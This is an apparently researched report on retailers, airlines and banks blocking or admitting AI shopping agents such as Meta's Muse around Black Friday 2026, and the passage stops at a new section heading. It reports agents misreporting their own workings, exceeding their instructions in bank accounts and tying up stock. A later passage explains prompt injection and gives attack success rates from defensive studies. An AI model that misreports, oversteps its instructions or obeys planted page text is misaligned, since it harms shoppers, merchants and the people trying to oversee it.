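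Herrera's sources also say Amazon's executives fear a weaker relationship with customers. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) presents the dispute as one over who owns that relationship. Many people now open Amazon first when they want to buy something. If they open Muse first, Amazon becomes one of several stores Muse can choose from, and it may have to compete for each order on price and delivery. That would be bad for Amazon but often good for shoppers, at least if Muse chooses in their interest rather than Meta's.

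Amazon keeps its customers partly because of what it knows about them. Jassy argued in October that Amazon's own assistant has an advantage because it already has access to a customer's purchase history, delivery address and payment details (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). An outside agent that can read the order history gets much of the same advantage, so Amazon has a commercial reason, as well as a privacy reason, to object when Muse opens a customer's past orders.

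### Alexa for Shopping

Amazon is building its own shopping agent, so it does not object to agents as such. It announced Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026 to replace Rufus, an assistant that summarised reviews and suggested products. Shoppers had to click an icon to use Rufus. The new assistant appears by default when people search, and may answer a query with an AI-written comparison or suggestions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). It can also manage shopping lists, answer questions about refunds and change recurring deliveries.

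Amazon has a clear reason to prefer Alexa for Shopping to Muse. By summarising search results, Alexa for Shopping could also lead people to look at fewer sponsored listings, but Amazon decides what it displays and can include paid products. Amazon also keeps the record of the conversation.

Amazon says more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the past 12 months, and that their interactions with it grew 570% in a year. But Alexa for Shopping had existed for less than six months when Amazon published these figures, so the total presumably includes Rufus. Part of the growth probably came from moving the assistant from an optional icon to the search bar. Someone who searches for "pushchair" and gets an AI answer may be counted as a user even if they didn't choose to use the assistant.

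Jassy also said that US customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't. This doesn't show that the assistant makes people spend more, because people are more likely to want advice about a pushchair than about toilet paper, and pushchairs cost more. The 35% gap Walmart reported for its assistant, Sparky, has the same problem.

The most quoted figure is $12 billion in incremental sales. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, attributes it to the consulting firm Kearney, which said that Amazon's assistant supported that amount "last year", or 2% of total business. Last year was 2025, so the assistant was Rufus, and articles that credit the sales to Alexa for Shopping are mistaken.

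"Incremental" should mean sales that Amazon would not otherwise have made. To measure them properly, Amazon would have to give Rufus to some randomly chosen customers, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups bought. Counting everything people bought after talking to Rufus would give a much larger number, because many of them would have bought something anyway. Wahba gives no method for the figure, so it's hard to know which of these two measures it resembles. Even if the figure is right, $12 billion of sales would not make up for $12 billion of lost advertising, since most of the money from a sale pays for the goods and their delivery.

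### Buy for Me and the stationer

Amazon blocks Meta's shopping agent, but its own Buy for Me feature buys from other companies' websites. Around Christmas 2025, Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and does not sell on Amazon, noticed a burst of orders from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Amazon had copied her product listings into its own store and was placing orders with her on behalf of its customers.

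Burzio did not mind at first, because she was getting customers. Then people began to complain, because Amazon's AI-generated listings didn't always match the products. A small shop has to deal with these disappointed buyers even though it didn't write the descriptions.

Critics say Amazon's Buy for Me does to Burzio what Amazon won't let Meta do to Amazon. Amazon replies that Buy for Me identifies itself and that brands can opt out.

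| | Muse on Amazon | Buy for Me at Burzio's shop |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent's owner ask the store first? | No, according to Amazon | No |
| Does the agent identify itself? | No, according to Amazon | Yes, according to Amazon |
| Can the store get out? | Amazon asked, and Meta declined | Yes, by emailing Amazon |
| Whose account does the agent use? | The customer's own Amazon account | An email address that Amazon generates |

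Amazon's reply is partly convincing. The addresses did let Burzio identify who was behind the orders, and it is better for an agent to leave when asked than to stay. If the rule is that an agent must leave when a store tells it to, Amazon complies and Meta does not. Amazon's Conditions of Use contain roughly this rule.

But an opt-out doesn't establish consent, because merchants can only use it once they know the feature exists. Burzio learned of it from the orders, and until then Amazon treated her silence as permission. Small shops are also less likely than Amazon to have staff who study their traffic and notice a new agent within days.

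Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse with food delivery apps and travel agencies, which suggests that a company running a shopping agent should make an agreement first. Muse doesn't meet that standard, and neither does Amazon's Buy for Me, which offers an opt-out instead. The copying is also awkward for Amazon, because its own terms do not allow visitors to collect and use its product listings, descriptions or prices. If Burzio's website had the same terms, Amazon would apparently have broken them.

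Buy for Me limits a merchant's contact with its customers more than Muse limits Amazon's. When Muse places an order, it goes through the customer's own Amazon account, so Amazon can still email them. When Burzio received a Buy for Me order for her stationery, the customer's email was a string of gibberish at an Amazon address. She presumably had a name and a delivery address, but not the customer's own email address. Amazon's executives reportedly fear that their own customer relationships will be weakened in this way.

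Amazon could remove most of the inconsistency by asking merchants to opt in to Buy for Me. But many small shops would never answer, which would make the service less useful to customers. Meta could make the same argument against asking stores to opt in to Muse.

### Should Amazon be free to refuse?

One argument for Amazon's block is that a business may choose where to sell its goods, as Burzio did when she stayed off Amazon, and doesn't normally have to supply a rival. Amazon has spent decades building up its range, reviews and delivery network. If Muse can read all of this and present it inside Meta's app, Meta benefits from that investment and can use it to compete for the same advertisers. Competition law may limit a dominant company's freedom to refuse to supply a rival, but no court has applied it to Muse.

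Protecting the advertising is less clearly good for shoppers. The income may help Amazon keep delivery cheap, but sellers probably recover some of that $20 a pushchair through higher prices. If agents bypassed the advertisements, sellers might charge less, or Amazon might raise its commission to replace the money, so prices could fall or rise.

The block takes a choice away from shoppers. They can still ask Amazon's assistant for a pushchair, but it may not tell them that another store is cheaper. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes growing pressure from shoppers on retailers to allow AI agents.

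That pressure is the basis of Paul Graham's argument that the ban gives a competitor a rare chance to grow quickly. Competitors usually struggle to persuade people to visit an unfamiliar shop. An agent removes some of that difficulty because it doesn't avoid shops that are unfamiliar. It can also buy a pushchair from one store and a rain cover from another, so no single competitor has to match Amazon's range. But an agent can't solve the harder problem of delivery.

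The amounts were still small in October. If the roughly 2.5 million people who had shopped with Muse each made one purchase at the reported average of $200, they spent about $500 million, compared with Amazon's annual revenue of about $700 billion. That spending came within about six weeks of launch, so it could grow enough to matter. At that level, Amazon could wait without losing much revenue, and it can lift the block at any time. The risk is that Muse users get into the habit of shopping elsewhere and don't come back when the block is lifted.

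Jassy does not seem to intend the ban to last. He told analysts in October that Amazon expects to work with "horizontal agents", general assistants such as Muse that work across many stores, but believes Alexa for Shopping will be the main agent its customers use. The "fair exchange of value" he asked for in November would probably have to make up for some of the lost advertising revenue.

His other argument, that outside agents are still poor and few people use them, has some independent support. Visa tested 22 agents on shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the attempts ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, Wahba reports. But if so few people use these agents, allowing them would cost Amazon little advertising revenue for now. The commercial case for the block therefore depends on Amazon expecting the agents to get much better.

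## Which other stores let agents in, and which kept them out?

As of Black Friday, 27 November 2026, American retailers had no common policy on outside shopping agents. Some let agents buy, others let them browse but not pay, and several had made deals with agent makers to sell through their agents. Amazon had the strictest policy of those that reporters had confirmed.

Human Forward tested 200 websites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not allow an AI assistant to complete a purchase, according to 凤凰网, which relayed a Next Web story of 27 November. The account leaves out how Human Forward chose the sites and which assistants it used. Even a random sample of 200 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and the "half" covers only the large retailers and popular brands in the sample. An assistant can also fail at a store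 that does not object to it, so the result is a rough guide to how often an agent would fail to complete a purchase at a well-known store, but not to how many stores have decided to refuse agents.

Companies' own statements are firmer evidence, but they go out of date quickly. *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) collected several at the end of October. Two weeks later, *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) compared some of the largest online marketplaces and stores. The main source on travel sites is a Chinese commentary, *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (虎嗅网, 2026).

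| What outside agents may do | Business | Source (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a purchase | QVC | PYMNTS, 5 October |
| Complete a purchase | Shops in Shopify's catalogue | Apetrei, 13 November |
| Shop under a deal with Meta | Walmart, Wayfair, Sephora | Tiarsmith, 24 September |
| Shop under a deal with Meta | Gap, Best Buy | Slashdot, 18 October |
| Order only with human review | eBay | Apetrei, 13 November |
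| No checkout | Kohl's, Tapestry (Coach, Kate Spade) | Yildirim, 27 October |
| No ticket purchases | Delta Air Lines | Yildirim, 27 October |
| Browse on some occasions | Target | Apetrei, 13 November |
| Depends on the agent | Chewy, Neiman Marcus | Yildirim, 27 October |
| Enter only if the agent's maker pays | Yelp | Slashdot, 18 October |
| Nothing | Amazon | Apetrei, 13 November |
| Nothing, apparently | Booking | 虎嗅网, 19 October |

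### What the open stores gain

Goswami reported that Shopify had welcomed Muse by 22 September, two days after Amazon banned it. By mid-November Shopify had opened a catalogue of 1 billion listings so that agents could buy for shoppers. The company has much less reason than Amazon to guard shoppers' attention. It mainly sells software and payment services to other companies' shops, so it can earn money from an order however the customer found the product.

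The shops may have had little say in letting agents in. Neely mentions that Google automatically enrolled Shopify merchants in agent checkout. Hunt (2026), in *Your Store Is 'Agent-Ready' By Default, We Tested 122 Shopify Stores*, found that agents could build a checkout at these stores but couldn't answer basic questions about delivery or cancellation. An agent could therefore have a pushchair ready to pay for without knowing whether it would arrive before the customer's holiday, and the shop would have to deal with the return if it arrived too late. Burzio had a similar problem with Amazon's Buy for Me, although a Shopify merchant at least has a contract with the company that let agents in.

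Some stores chose to partner with Meta. Zuckerberg named Walmart, Wayfair and Sephora on 24 September at Meta Connect, the company's annual conference, Tiarsmith reports. By mid-October, The Verge also listed Gap and Best Buy, in a report quoted by Slashdot. Meta hasn't disclosed what percentage of each transaction it will take.

Such a fee could cost a store less than advertising, because the store pays only when Muse makes a sale. If Meta charged 3%, for example, the store would pay $9 on a $300 pushchair, compared with the $20 that the seller in the earlier example spent on sponsored clicks. The store also reaches Muse's users, but it then depends on Meta for those customers, and Meta could raise the fee once it has enough of them.

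Tiarsmith uses share prices to show how investors judged the partnerships. Walmart's shares rose 2.9% between the morning of 21 September and the evening of 23 September, while Amazon's fell 3.6%. But according to the article, Zuckerberg named the partners a day later, so investors could only have been responding to the announcement if they had heard about it early. Shares in Wayfair, also a partner, fell by more than 5% that week.

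Walmart also sells advertising, so agents threaten it in some of the same ways they threaten Amazon. It is trying to limit the damage through its arrangement with Gemini, Google's AI assistant. A shopper can find a Walmart product in Gemini, but once they pick it, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. PYMNTS describes this as a bet that Walmart can let AI in "without giving the customer away". Walmart can presumably suggest related products and keep its own record of the sale, and Google gives people another reason to shop in Gemini.

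A store that sells through another company's assistant risks losing that sales channel. By October 2025, Walmart had agreed to sell inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI removed the Instant Checkout feature in March 2026.

Target also chose Gemini. Parisi (2026) reported that Target warned customers about the partnership in April 2026, before it started. Target evidently wanted the extra sales but expected some of them to cause trouble.

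Muse tried to shop at Amazon by visiting the website and buying as a person does, an approach that most of these deals avoid. When OpenAI and Google released their browser agents, many developers and merchants imagined personal shoppers that would work this way. Many sites took the agents for bots and blocked them, and according to The Information, most AI and commerce companies largely gave up on the idea. Meta returned to it with Muse, which partly explains why so many stores had to work out a policy in the autumn of 2026.

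### Stores that stop agents at the checkout

Kohl's, a department store chain, and Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, don't let agents complete purchases on their sites, according to Yildirim, who cites The Wall Street Journal. Agents can presumably still read the product pages, since neither company is reported to have banned that.

Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout, PYMNTS reports. A customer may therefore be able to buy a Coach handbag through Google's tools but not by sending Muse to Coach's website. Human Forward's test could have counted a company like this as refusing agents, even though it sells through AI elsewhere.

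eBay's user agreement prohibits tools such as "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots", meaning bots run by a language model, that place orders without human review. In 2025 Shopify had a similar rule. Muse is supposed to ask its user before buying, so Meta could argue that it meets eBay's condition. eBay can't see the user's approval, however, and would have to take Meta's word for it.

The rule on orders still let Muse browse listings. For several weeks, one eBay user had Muse compile a daily digest of watches for sale, with links, prices, shipping details and notes on condition or style. Then Muse stopped retrieving listings and told the user that eBay had blocked it. When The Verge tried other searches, Muse sometimes sent people to outside sites that copied eBay's listings. Apetrei reports that Muse's access was still erratic on 12 November.

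eBay's spokesperson, Sybille St. Arromand, at first declined to say whether the company had introduced new limits. After The Verge published its story, she said that eBay had no blanket ban. It permits AI search and some navigation by agents, she said, and blocks unauthorised scraping when it detects it, including the collection of data to train AI models. eBay did not explain why Muse had lost access, and Meta declined to comment.

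The watch digest may have been the problem. A program that comes back every day to copy prices and never buys anything looks like a scraper, so eBay's defences could have blocked it without anyone there deciding to exclude Muse. Or eBay may have been introducing a new block in stages, which would fit the erratic access equally well. Muse's own explanation is weak evidence, because it had misinformed the columnist Jason Aten about how it read his messages.

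Even after Muse lost access to eBay's listings, some users ended up on copies of them. A copied page may still show a watch that has already sold, and eBay doesn't control what else is on the page. That is a bad result for a seller with one watch, who would probably welcome a buyer from Muse.

Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* notes that eBay and Amazon both cite security and user experience, and concludes that the fight is "almost certainly about control". For eBay, these reasons are hard to separate, because it can hardly guarantee the user experience without some control over the agents involved. St. Arromand said the company was talking to potential partners and considering how agents could bring in new customers, while keeping the "end-to-end experience" that buyers and sellers expect.

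Other retailers decide agent by agent. Yildirim reports that Chewy, an online pet store, and the department store chain Neiman Marcus block some agents. The RealReal, which sells secondhand designer goods, said in October that it would make it harder for agents to log in, fill a basket and check out, after reporters showed how Muse could tie up its stock.

### Airlines, travel sites and Yelp

Accounts of Delta's policy differ. The Verge wrote in October that the airline was preventing agents from booking tickets. Yildirim, citing TechCrunch, reports that Delta said it does not yet allow agents to buy them. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article that also relies on TechCrunch, reports that Delta said it had no integration for bookings through outside agents. According to that summary,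 Delta did not confirm that it was deliberately blocking any particular agent.

The Ukrainian version is the most informative, and it makes Delta look less hostile than the headlines do. An airline that hasn't built a connection for agents may be waiting to see whether one is worth building, though its passengers' agents still can't buy tickets.

United Airlines took a more active step, moving to restrict agents' access to its platforms, according to a 13 November headline in The Paypers, the payments news site that published Apetrei's article. 凤凰网 also lists the airline among companies that limit what agents can do. Also on 13 November, The Paypers reported that Travelport, which distributes airline tickets to travel sellers, had worked with Mastercard to complete a live flight booking by an agent. So agents may be able to book some flights through a distributor even if an airline restricts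 its own site.

Airlines have a commercial reason for caution. They make money by selling upgrades, bags, seat selection and memberships while the customer is booking. 虎嗅网 argues that they lose that chance to sell when an agent does the searching, comparing and booking. The argument is stronger for upgrades than for bags. A traveller who needs to check a suitcase will still need to if an agent books the flight, but people often buy an upgrade only because the airline offered it at the right moment.

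The same commentary reports that, of the two big travel booking companies, Booking refuses agents and Expedia cooperates with them. Both earn their money as intermediaries between travellers and hotels or airlines, a role that agents could take over. Booking may hope to delay this, while Expedia may prefer to be the company that agents book through. Since they face much the same threat, their different choices are some evidence that nobody in the industry yet knows which policy is better.

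Yelp, a review site for restaurants and other local businesses, told TechCrunch that it admits only agents whose makers pay for its data licensing programme. Neely calls this "a price list, not a principle". That is probably right, but Yelp has a better case for charging than most shops do. A shop that lets an agent read its pages may get an order in return. Yelp mainly offers reviews, and an agent can use them to book a table elsewhere without showing anyone an advertisement.

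### Blocks that nobody intended

The best example of an accidental block is at Walmart, one of Meta's partners. Muse ran into checks on Walmart's website that ask visitors to confirm they are human. According to InternetUA, Walmart said it hadn't created them specifically to stop Muse.

A store that signed a deal with Meta may have turned its agent away because nobody had added an exception for Muse to the store's bot detection. The people who negotiate partnerships don't usually run those systems. The deal may also cover only certain kinds of order, so that Muse looks like any other bot when it opens the ordinary website.

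Apetrei says Target allows agents to browse in some instances and blocks them in others. Target may have a policy that distinguishes between agents or tasks, or its detection system may catch some visits and miss others.

The evidence of deliberate refusal is strongest for Amazon. The Verge reported in October that, according to users, OpenAI's Dots and an agent from a company called Instinct can't use Amazon either. The press has reported a policy at Kohl's and at Tapestry. The only evidence for Adidas, Cars.com and Amtrak is complaints from users.

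Some failures may have nothing to do with blocking. 凤凰网 reports that Muse failed to buy wiper blades from AutoZone, a car parts chain, and after 17 hours suggested that the user order them from Amazon. The cause could have been AutoZone's bot detection, a fault in its checkout or a mistake by Muse.

Accidental blocks are easier to fix than deliberate ones, since the store wants the order and only has to recognise the agent. They may also become less common. Retailers spent 2026 preparing their sites for agents, and Wahba describes the holiday season as more of a dress rehearsal than a debut. Some stores that turned agents away in November may not have finished that work.

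### Does a closed store lose customers?

Supporters of open access argue that a store that refuses agents loses customers, even if it never sees the loss. In *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend* (the headline continues "someone else"), Ginzburg (2026) writes that agents don't complain when a site turns them away but stop sending it customers. Meta said much the same about the blocks on Muse, arguing that a business that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer behind it. Ginzburg runs an AI company, Encore AI, and Meta wants stores to admit Muse, so both have an interest in retailers believing this.

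The argument is plausible when a customer doesn't care where a product comes from. An agent looking for a folding pushchair under $300 will probably choose from the shops it can access. The argument is less plausible when the customer has already settled on a Coach handbag or a Delta flight, because they can finish the purchase themselves.

There is little sign so far that blocking agents has hurt Amazon. PYMNTS reported in October that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own website. Most of these shoppers used AI for research and then bought the product themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens when an agent does the buying. It was also published only two weeks after the Muse block, too soon for shopping habits to have changed much. But it suggests that Amazon can keep agents out and still get orders from people who use AI to decide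 what to buy. At AutoZone, the failed order even sent a customer towards Amazon, though Amazon had blocked Muse two months before the story appeared.

A smaller store can't count on that. If Muse fails to open an unfamiliar pushchair shop, its user may never learn the shop exists. Yelp and eBay, like Amazon, may be able to bargain because they have enough material that agents' makers want. Most shops have much less to bargain with, which may be why Shopify's openness to agents, which applies to all of them at once, matters more than any single retailer's policy.

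## What security and fraud risks did businesses cite before Black Friday?

Banks made the strongest security case against AI agents in the weeks before Black Friday. They objected mainly to agents that sign in with a customer's password, because anyone who controls a bank login may be able to move money. Stores had to worry about fraud checks that no longer recognise the buyer and about agents that tie up stock without buying it. These risks are real, but most justify limiting what agents may do more than banning all agents.

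### Agents that log in as the customer

An agent with a bank customer's user name and password can sign in on the bank's website and read the balance. The bank receives a correct password and can't tell what the customer asked the agent to do. A customer who only wants to know whether they can afford a $300 pushchair has therefore also given the agent access to their savings and the page for sending payments.

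Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, told analysts on 13 October that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because of the risk to clients and to the bank itself (Hong, 2026, *You don't want rogue agents*). A spokesperson said the bank turns away agents when it detects them using customers' banking credentials.

CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reported that banks had already detected personal agents inside accounts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report of 22 October, named JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk.

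The more serious allegation is that some agents went beyond their instructions. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) attributes this to Axios and adds that Reuters could not immediately verify the detections. A bank would also find this hard to establish, because its records show what an agent did, but only the customer and the agent's maker know what the customer had asked for.

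Banks also warned customers that they might be held responsible if AI agents misused their accounts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) relays an X post saying that Dimon warned responsibility for misuse could shift, which is weak evidence of his exact words. Wells Fargo's position is better documented. Three days before Black Friday, PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the bank was telling customers they were responsible for what their agents did with their money. Such a warning may discourage people from sharing passwords, but it doesn't stop an agent that already has one. PYMNTS's *Amex Plans Job Cuts, Sets AI Rules as Gen Z Spending Jumps* (2026) reported that American Express was also setting rules for outside AI.

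Despite JPMorgan's refusal, its customers can presumably still share their balances with Muse through Plaid, a data company that has an agreement with the bank. JPMorgan supports "open banking", in which a customer authorises a data company to pass account information to an app. Muse uses Plaid to show people their balances, transactions and investments.

This kind of connection can let an agent read an account but not make payments from it. Banks were considering such "read-only" access in October, according to inews24's *AI가 고객 계좌에 멋대로 접속⋯美은행 '비상'* (2026), a South Korean summary of the Axios report. Scalable Capital, a German bank, had gone further in August. Its customers can use ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to place trades, but they must approve each one. Bad trades are still possible, but the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money, so a confused or hijacked assistant can't send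 a customer's savings to a stranger.

Banks also have commercial reasons for caution. JPMorgan's dispute with Plaid in 2025 ended with a paid agreement, after the bank found that only 13% of data requests to its systems came from customers making transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). A personal agent could also move a customer's savings to whichever bank paid the most interest. That would be good for the customer, but an economist cited by inews24 warned that many agents doing it at once could cause a bank run. The Chinese commentary that discussed Booking and Expedia argued in its headline that banks fear losing deposits more than theft. Both fears are probably genuine, and shared passwords are dangerous whichever is greater.

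Amazon can make a similar but weaker argument about passwords. A thief can't withdraw savings from an Amazon account, but can order goods with a saved card. Amazon could reduce the risk by giving agents a separate login that allows orders only to addresses the customer has used before, up to a spending limit. Until it offers something like that, it has to accept or refuse an agent that holds the full password, and refusing is reasonable. Refusing becomes harder to justify over time, because Amazon has the money and engineers to build an alternative.

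### Agents that hold a card number

On 13 November The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan was also blocking agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers had given the agents the card number. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which relays the report.

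The banks' different choices are understandable, because a card number is less dangerous than a bank password. It doesn't give access to a savings account, and the bank can cancel the card and issue another. But a card number can be used repeatedly, so one that a customer types into a conversation with an agent could be stolen and used months later.

Muse can use Stripe's one-time virtual card, which removes most of that danger. But merchants say it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept, so a shop with thin margins might not want the order.

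Many shoppers seem to share the banks' caution. In PYMNTS's research, only 35% of consumers would let an agent access their saved payment credentials, and 52% wanted to choose how to pay when an agent reached the checkout on a $300 purchase. People may act differently from how they answer a survey once an agent has found a product they want.

### Fraud checks that no longer recognise the buyer

When a card order arrives, a store has little time to judge whether the buyer owns the card. It can check whether the order comes from a familiar phone or computer, whether the network address fits, and whether the buyer behaves like the account's owner. A buyer who uses a new device, goes straight to an expensive product and pays at once raises much more suspicion than a regular customer who browses for ten minutes on their usual phone.

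An agent that runs in the cloud replaces most of these signals with its own. If Muse buys the pushchair, the store may see an unfamiliar machine that goes quickly to one product and pays. A criminal's bot using a stolen card behaves the same way. The customer's name, delivery address and past orders are still useful, but a thief who has broken into the account has those too.

The store can then mistakenly refuse an honest order because it looks like theft, or relax its checks for agents and let more thieves through. Recognising the agent solves only part of the problem, because a thief can install Muse as easily as anyone else. With a reliable label, the store would know which company made the software, but not whether the person giving the instructions owned the card.

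The identical browser fingerprints in Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that a store may also struggle to tell one customer's agent from another's. The evidence that any of this has increased fraud is much weaker, and some of the most prominent warnings about bots come from companies such as Akamai that sell protection against them.

Criminals use AI agents against retailers. In September 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, described a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Hong cites the alliance's note alongside Dimon's remarks. But these agents were hacking tools, not consumer shopping products, and a ban on Muse would not have stopped them. The campaign matters to stores mainly because other criminals may later shop with the stolen cards.

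As a rough calculation, suppose a store earns $20 on an honest $200 order and loses the full $200 on a fraudulent one. Ten honest orders then make up for one fraud, so a full ban that lost all the honest orders would save money only if more than one in 11 agent orders were fraudulent. Some customers would place the order themselves after a ban, and if half did, the threshold would fall to about one in 21. Both are high fraud rates, but the threshold would be lower for a store with thinner margins.

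Many stores could do better by treating an agent's order like one from a new device. A store could accept a $15 refill going to an address the customer has used for years, but ask the customer to confirm a $2,000 laptop going somewhere new. The store would need to reach the customer directly, for example on their phone, because an agent that can read their email might answer for them. A temporary ban is easier to defend for a small shop that doesn't have the staff or software to do this.

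### Goods held without a purchase

The RealReal reserves an item for 20 minutes when a shopper puts it in the basket. This gives people time to decide, and it works because most of them soon buy the item or lose interest. But a shopping agent can persist in keeping an item reserved, which takes almost no effort from its user.

In October, Mia Sato, a reporter for The Verge, tested what Muse could do with this feature. Muse kept ten listings unavailable to other shoppers for hours, although Sato did not plan to buy any of them, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026). Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) points out that these were one-of-a-kind items. A shopper who wanted one of the handbags, for example, could not buy another copy.

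The test exposes a weakness in the safeguards around Muse, though it involved only one reporter and ten items and doesn't show that real customers were doing the same. Asking the user to approve a purchase doesn't help when there is no purchase, and here the user wanted the items held. Accurately labeling Muse's requests would not have released the items either. Yildirim observes that the harm also falls on shoppers who don't use agents.

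The RealReal responded by strengthening its defences against bots, which makes it harder for agents to buy items as well as reserve them. That goes further than the problem requires. The store could instead limit how long one account may reserve the same item, which would work equally well against a determined person and wouldn't depend on recognising agents. But with the holiday season a month away, tightening the bot defences may have been quicker than redesigning the basket.

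On 8 October the company extended Ask TRR, its own AI tool built with Google's Gemini technology, to all 45 million of its members. Like Amazon, it was expanding an AI tool it controls while making it harder for outside agents to operate.

### Hostile text on a web page

Prompt injection is the planting of hidden instructions in text that an agent reads. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's content together and has no fully reliable way to determine which instructions to follow. An attacker only needs to write something on a page that the agent later opens, and doesn't need the customer's password or access to the agent.

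In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured how often such attacks work by planting instructions for web agents on test copies of a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. The agents began to follow the planted instructions in up to 86% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Often the agents were not capable enough to finish the attack, which the researchers called "security by incompetence". This is poor protection because a more capable agent might succeed.

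Later results from the AI company Anthropic were more encouraging. In August 2025, it reported in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. By November 2025, it reported an attack success rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker who kept adjusting the attack. The tests differed, so the fall from 11.2% to about 1% does not measure progress exactly, and Anthropic was testing its own product. None of these studies covered Muse, which came out almost a year later.

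If 100,000 agents at a large store read a listing that contained a hostile instruction, even a 1% success rate could mean that about 1,000 of them followed it. An approval step would protect only the shoppers who read what they were approving.

Amazon had warned that agents could be hijacked in its dispute with Perplexity, but the appeal court found the evidence of a cyberattack risk limited. The research supports Amazon's general point more strongly than the court thought that evidence did. But an attack through a product review also depends on text that the store publishes, and a store can check reviews for hostile instructions as it already checks for fake reviews.

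Blocking agents would protect a store's customers from hostile text on its own pages. It would also stop an agent that had picked up a bad instruction elsewhere, such as in an email, from placing an order there. But it would also stop the much larger number of agents that nobody has attacked. Letting agents search freely but requiring a person to confirm the product, price and address would prevent much of the harm with less inconvenience to shoppers.

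### Fake shops

Scammers can use AI to copy a real shop's website, including its logo and product photographs, and offer the goods at a tempting price. An agent searching for the cheapest pushchair may buy from the copy. On 26 November, the day before Black Friday, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported that agents often can't tell these copies from real shops.

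Spokeo, which gathers data on people and businesses, found 65 fake sites imitating 60 brands, according to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026). A study by Podqi found that more than 18% of chatbot answers pointed to fraudulent or invalid websites.

Neither figure measures how often an agent buys from a fake shop. Spokeo counted sites, not purchases. Podqi's 18% covers chatbot answers and combines fraudulent sites with addresses that don't work, so it is not a fraud rate.

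Fake shops endanger shoppers, but they give genuine shops no reason to block agents. Blocking could even make the problem worse, because scammers benefit from letting agents in, and an agent that real shops have turned away may be more likely to end up at a copy. In a similar case, Muse sent some users to outside sites that had copied eBay's listings.

Agent makers are better placed than shops to deal with this. They could check a website's age, compare its address with the brand's real one, and require extra confirmation before a first payment to an unknown seller. A one-time card number would prevent a second charge, though the shopper could still lose the first payment.

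### Why the holidays raised the stakes

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). That figure probably includes many who only wanted gift ideas from a chatbot, but even a small share of shoppers using agents can cause trouble when stores are busiest.

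Suppose a store normally receives 20,000 orders a day, finds 1% of them suspicious, and has enough staff to check those 200. If Black Friday brings 100,000 orders, the staff have 1,000 to check at the same rate. If shopping agents place another 2,000 orders and the fraud system flags them all, the same staff have 3,000 to check. The store can let some orders through unchecked, delay deliveries or refuse orders automatically. A store that expects this may prefer to keep agents out until January.

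Mistakes also do more harm at this time of year. If a store wrongly cancels the pushchair order on Black Friday, the discount may be gone before the customer can try again. If an agent holds a handbag for three hours during a sale, the seller may miss the people most willing to buy it. Both arguments support limits for a few busy weeks better than they support a permanent ban.

Cheq, a cybersecurity company, recorded a hundredfold increase in agent traffic over 45 days after the release of Muse and other consumer agents, according to *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026). Cheq sells a service that verifies shopping agents, so it benefits when stores worry about them. Even if the figure is accurate, it may mean little because the traffic started from a very low level. For example, growth from one visit in 100,000 to one in 1,000 is a hundredfold increase,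 and Angelo notes that agents' share was still small.

More visits from agents don't necessarily mean more fraud. By Black Friday, nobody appears to have published a measured figure for fraud losses caused by shopping agents. To measure these losses, a store would need to know which orders came from agents and wait for cardholders to dispute the fraudulent ones, which can take months. Losses from the 2026 holidays may therefore not be clear until well into 2027, and stores will struggle to count them if agents don't identify themselves.

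## How much did agents buy in the 2026 holidays, and who pays for their mistakes?

AI agents placed well under 1% of online orders on the busiest days of the 2026 holiday season. Many more people followed a link from an AI assistant to a store and paid there themselves. If an agent buys the wrong thing, its user usually has to return it or bear the cost, because few companies have promised to cover agents' mistakes.

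### Shoppers who arrived from an AI assistant

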